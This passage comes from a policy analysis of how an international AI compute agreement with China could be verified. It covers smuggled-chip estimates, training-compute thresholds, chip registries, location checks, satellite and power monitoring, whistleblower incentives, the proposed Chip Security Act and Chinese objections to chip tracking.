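Smuggling matters most for a promise to declare every chip. If China's baseline declaration listed only the 1.2 million H100e that came from legal imports and Chinese production, it would appear to match trade records, even though the true total could be between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. A declaration of 1.86 million, which includes the median estimate for smuggled chips, would look more honest but could still be almost a million short.

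A limit on the size of a training run is less sensitive to hidden chips, provided the limit is high, because a cheater would have to link enough of them together to exceed it. Chips spread across many cities, with a few hundred in each, might never exceed it.

A freeze on new data centers mainly restricts buildings, which are easier to check than chips. But an owner can put better chips into an old building. Replacing 10,000 A100s with 10,000 B200s would raise a site's computing power from about 3,150 to 25,300 H100e, and smuggled chips in storage would be a ready supply for such upgrades. If the freeze is meant to hold computing power steady, inspectors also have to check which chips go into existing sites.

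Hidden chips would matter more under a pause than their share of the total suggests, because if China switched off everything it had declared, only the undeclared chips would still be running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. Existing AI services could continue, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off. Replicas like those in the Supermicro case could pass for switched-off servers, so inspectors would need to see the chips working before sealing them.

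### How many chips a large training run needs

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed it achieves, times the seconds it runs. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

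This is a large run by most standards. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶, and the biggest runs of 2026 were probably larger. DeepSeek's V3 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ if its chips also ran at 40% of peak.

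Proposed treaties would set very different limits on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The example would exceed the two lowest ceilings but not the other two, which are both 10²⁷.

At the same efficiency, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 290,000 H100s, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. The top of the range would allow 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time. The two ends differ by 1.3 million H100e, enough for 13 runs the size of the example. These totals assume that one developer could use all the chips together, which is very unlikely because smugglers sold them to many buyers.

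A better estimate of smuggling would therefore help in checking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would hardly help with a limit of 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁵ takes only about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days, or 0.4% of the median estimate of smuggled chips. Even at the low end of the range, China would have a hundred times as many smuggled chips as it needed to reach that limit.

### Registries and the chips already sold

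Proposals for checking AI agreements have long depended on knowing where the chips are. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, so that a developer could later prove how it had trained the model. The scheme would fail if a developer had other chips inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory.

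Most later proposals kept that idea. Seven of the eight in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a registry of chip locations. But only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade: the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) by Akash Wasil and colleagues. The omission seems serious given the smuggling cases, because a registry is only as accurate as the information owners provide.

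A registry would track each chip after its first sale, so a manufacturer's sales records can't replace it. Lenovo's records would have shown Hao Global's first chips as being in the United States. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a "chain of custody" in which every firm in the supply chain documents where it stores components and to whom it transfers them. Inspectors would also check the factories, using cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

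Checking is fairly practical for new chips because so few companies could make them in secret. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for some years.

The Sophgo case shows the risk of relying on a registry that tracks dies only until they leave the factory. The dies came from TSMC, the most closely watched factory in the industry, yet such a registry would have listed Sophgo as their owner. Inspectors would have had to follow the dies into finished processors. They would also need access to SMIC's factories in China, or an agreement to halt production there.

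A registry would cover chips that smugglers have already delivered only if their Chinese owners declared them. Even owners who intend to keep the pledge have a reason not to, because a serial number could help American prosecutors find the supplier and stop further deliveries. An agreement could reduce this incentive by barring the use of declarations in export cases, but Washington might not want to give up the evidence.

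Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten subtract those chips and others that researchers could probably trace, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. The true figure could be higher, because a chip sold to a front company has a known owner on paper, so researchers may count many smuggled chips as traced.

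### Location checks and tests of working chips

A common form of location check times a signal's round trip between a trusted server and a chip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. An owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

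In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that reports a chip's location. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs would have to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. The software currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

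If Megaspeed's chips had used such software, Nvidia could probably have explained much of the gap of 50,000 without visiting a warehouse. A chip that stopped responding would be a lead even if its location were unknown. CNAS recommended location checks partly because they would show which devices had disappeared and which exporters had handled them.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data center from its neighbor, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Nvidia's signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, while Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of the chips smuggled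 through 2025 were older models.

The greatest weakness in checking a pledge is that nobody can query a chip they don't know about. Location checks can confirm that declared chips are where China says they are, but they would never reach an undeclared chip on a closed network in Inner Mongolia.

Inspectors could detect replica servers by sending each chip an unpredictable calculation and requiring an answer within seconds, signed with a secret key stored inside the chip. An empty casing would fail this test, but a fraudster could cable it to a real chip elsewhere. To catch that, inspectors could disconnect the network and measure the server's electricity use, since a busy eight-chip server draws several kilowatts.

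Inspectors could test a random sample instead of every machine. If 5% of a large declared stock were fake, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. The sample would have to be random, and the owner must not know in advance which machines will be tested. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly had time to prepare the warehouse and manage the auditors' visit.

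Passing the test would prove only that the chips worked that day. DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly showed inspectors real servers, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. Inspectors could guard against this by returning without notice or leaving cameras and seals in place.

They may also need to know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent "layers" of checks on large-scale use:

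- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

With several layers of checks, a cheat who hacked the chips would still have to deceive the power sensors and keep the staff quiet. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and they give reasons to think that the security features in current chips can be hacked. The other three layers need no new technology, so in the next few years checking a pledge would have to rely heavily on people.

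### What satellites and power records can reveal

Satellite images can reveal large data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100e produces about ten megawatts of heat and could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A large array of cooling towers next to a building that small would look odd from space.

They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that identified every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is one open-source project whose sample included few small sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Still, the smaller a data center is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The next table combines their findings with the training calculation, again assuming 40% of peak speed.

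| Size of site | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Hard to hide, even deliberately |
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Usually visible, but the owner may be able to hide it |
| 1,000 H100e | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Cooling resembles a hospital's or hotel's |
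| 100 H100e | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | Fits in a 12-meter container |

Satellites therefore work well for checking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because only a site that is hard to hide could exceed it within a year. They do not work well for a limit of 10²⁵, which 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building could exceed. A limit of 10²⁶ is a difficult case, because a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 H100e could exceed it in less than ten months.

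A declared data center could also hold more chips than its owner admits, and satellites can't count the chips under a roof. Electricity records would help, but inspectors would need cooperation from Chinese utilities to get them. The records would be harder to interpret outside known data centers, where a ten-megawatt load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a university campus.

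Small secret sites would still be a problem in an agreement that restricts AI research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that cheats could develop and use better algorithms at these sites. Monitoring would at least prevent them from using those algorithms on the large declared clusters.

### Finding out in time

Smuggling schemes have typically taken about two years to reach a public charge, and in that time a cluster could complete seven training runs of 100 days each. A late discovery can still be used to correct a baseline declaration, but it can't undo a training run, and a trained model is easier to copy and hide than the chips that produced it.

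An insider could shorten the delay by reporting a scheme. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and Operation Gatekeeper's warehouse workers allegedly took instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly planned for about 100 workers to stage a single audit. If each of 100 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a scheme, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would report it.

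Paying whistleblowers might raise those odds. CNAS proposed rewards modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would have created a similar program for export violations.

These rewards would work much better on a freight agent in Singapore than on an engineer at a secret state laboratory. The engineer might risk prison and have no way to leave the country or spend the reward. The state could also choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression but say it is unclear how well such programs work. Regular private interviews between inspectors and staff would help somewhat, since an engineer could speak up without making the first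 contact.

### American legislation on chip location

The United States may soon require some of these checks by law, though only for its export rules. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have let exporters comply through periodic audits, certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips, or location signals sent to a trusted server.

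The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests it considers at least some tracking workable.

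In July 2026, senators prepared to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

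The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the requirement might not start until the end of 2027. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including audits, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". The Supermicro allegations support her argument that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners can otherwise move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive.

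Even a strict version of the law would do little to help check a pledge in its first years. It would produce better records of chips sold from about 2028, but it could not make the owners of chips already smuggled into China install tracking software. It also wouldn't cover Huawei's processors. And the data would go to American officials, whom China is unlikely to accept as neutral inspectors.

### The dispute over trust

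Skeptics see the smuggling cases as proof that a Chinese pledge would be worthless. CNAS notes that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that the smugglers have rarely faced penalties. CNAS was writing about export controls, not pledges, but its point fits the skeptics' argument. They can add that some buyers were state-affiliated institutions, and that local governments approved data center plans that openly named banned chips. Officials who ignored the export controls might also ignore a pledge.

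Others reply that the smugglers broke American law, but China never agreed to the export controls, and reselling the chips is legal there. The defendants are traders and company insiders, not Chinese officials. A government that tolerates evasion of a rival's sanctions may still keep an agreement it signed for its own benefit. In 2025 Beijing restricted imports of the H20, which suggests it can control what its companies buy when it wants to.

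The second argument is stronger on intent, because the cases provide little evidence of how Beijing would treat an obligation of its own. They provide much more evidence of how easily someone can hide chips. If the charges are true, a few traders with rented warehouses hid thousands of servers for more than a year, and a government would have far greater resources.

But a government that had signed an agreement could also open records that investigators now lack. China's customs data show far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending, and the original declarations might identify many of the importers. Investment approvals, public tenders and electricity bills could help locate the chips. China could edit the files before sharing them, but it would be hard to make customs, power and company records all agree.

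Under a compute pledge, inspectors could also treat a refusal of access as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest. At present, a Chinese company that turns away American officials isn't breaking any promise to them.

Supporters of an agreement also argue that large sites are hard to hide. The evidence supports this for clusters of 100,000 H100e, and Bloomberg's reporters found the planned site in Xinjiang from public documents. It doesn't support the claim for much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e.

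States do not need to trust each other to make an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, as Baker and colleagues point out, and checked each other's compliance directly. In practice, an agreement depends on whether inspectors could find a violation large enough to matter before it was complete. Today they probably could if the limit were 10²⁷ operations, but probably couldn't if it were 10²⁵.

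### Chinese views

Beijing has denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has also treated tracking features as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches".

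Software that reports a chip's location to an American company could reveal where China's most important data centers are, and Chinese officials may reasonably fear that an update could also switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger. They advise caution with any checking device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use of that power.

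In September 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in Venice in calling for research on how states could verify AI safety claims. Their statement did not commit the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues think Beijing has retreated from stricter safety proposals, and they quote an argument from China's domestic debate that "[f]ailing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

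Separate monitoring devices may be easier for China to accept than features inside American chips. Both governments could examine the design, and inspectors could attach the devices to chips already in use. Huawei has implemented or announced security features that might eventually let its processors report what they are running. But American inspectors would have as much reason to distrust those reports as Chinese officials have to distrust reports from Nvidia chips.
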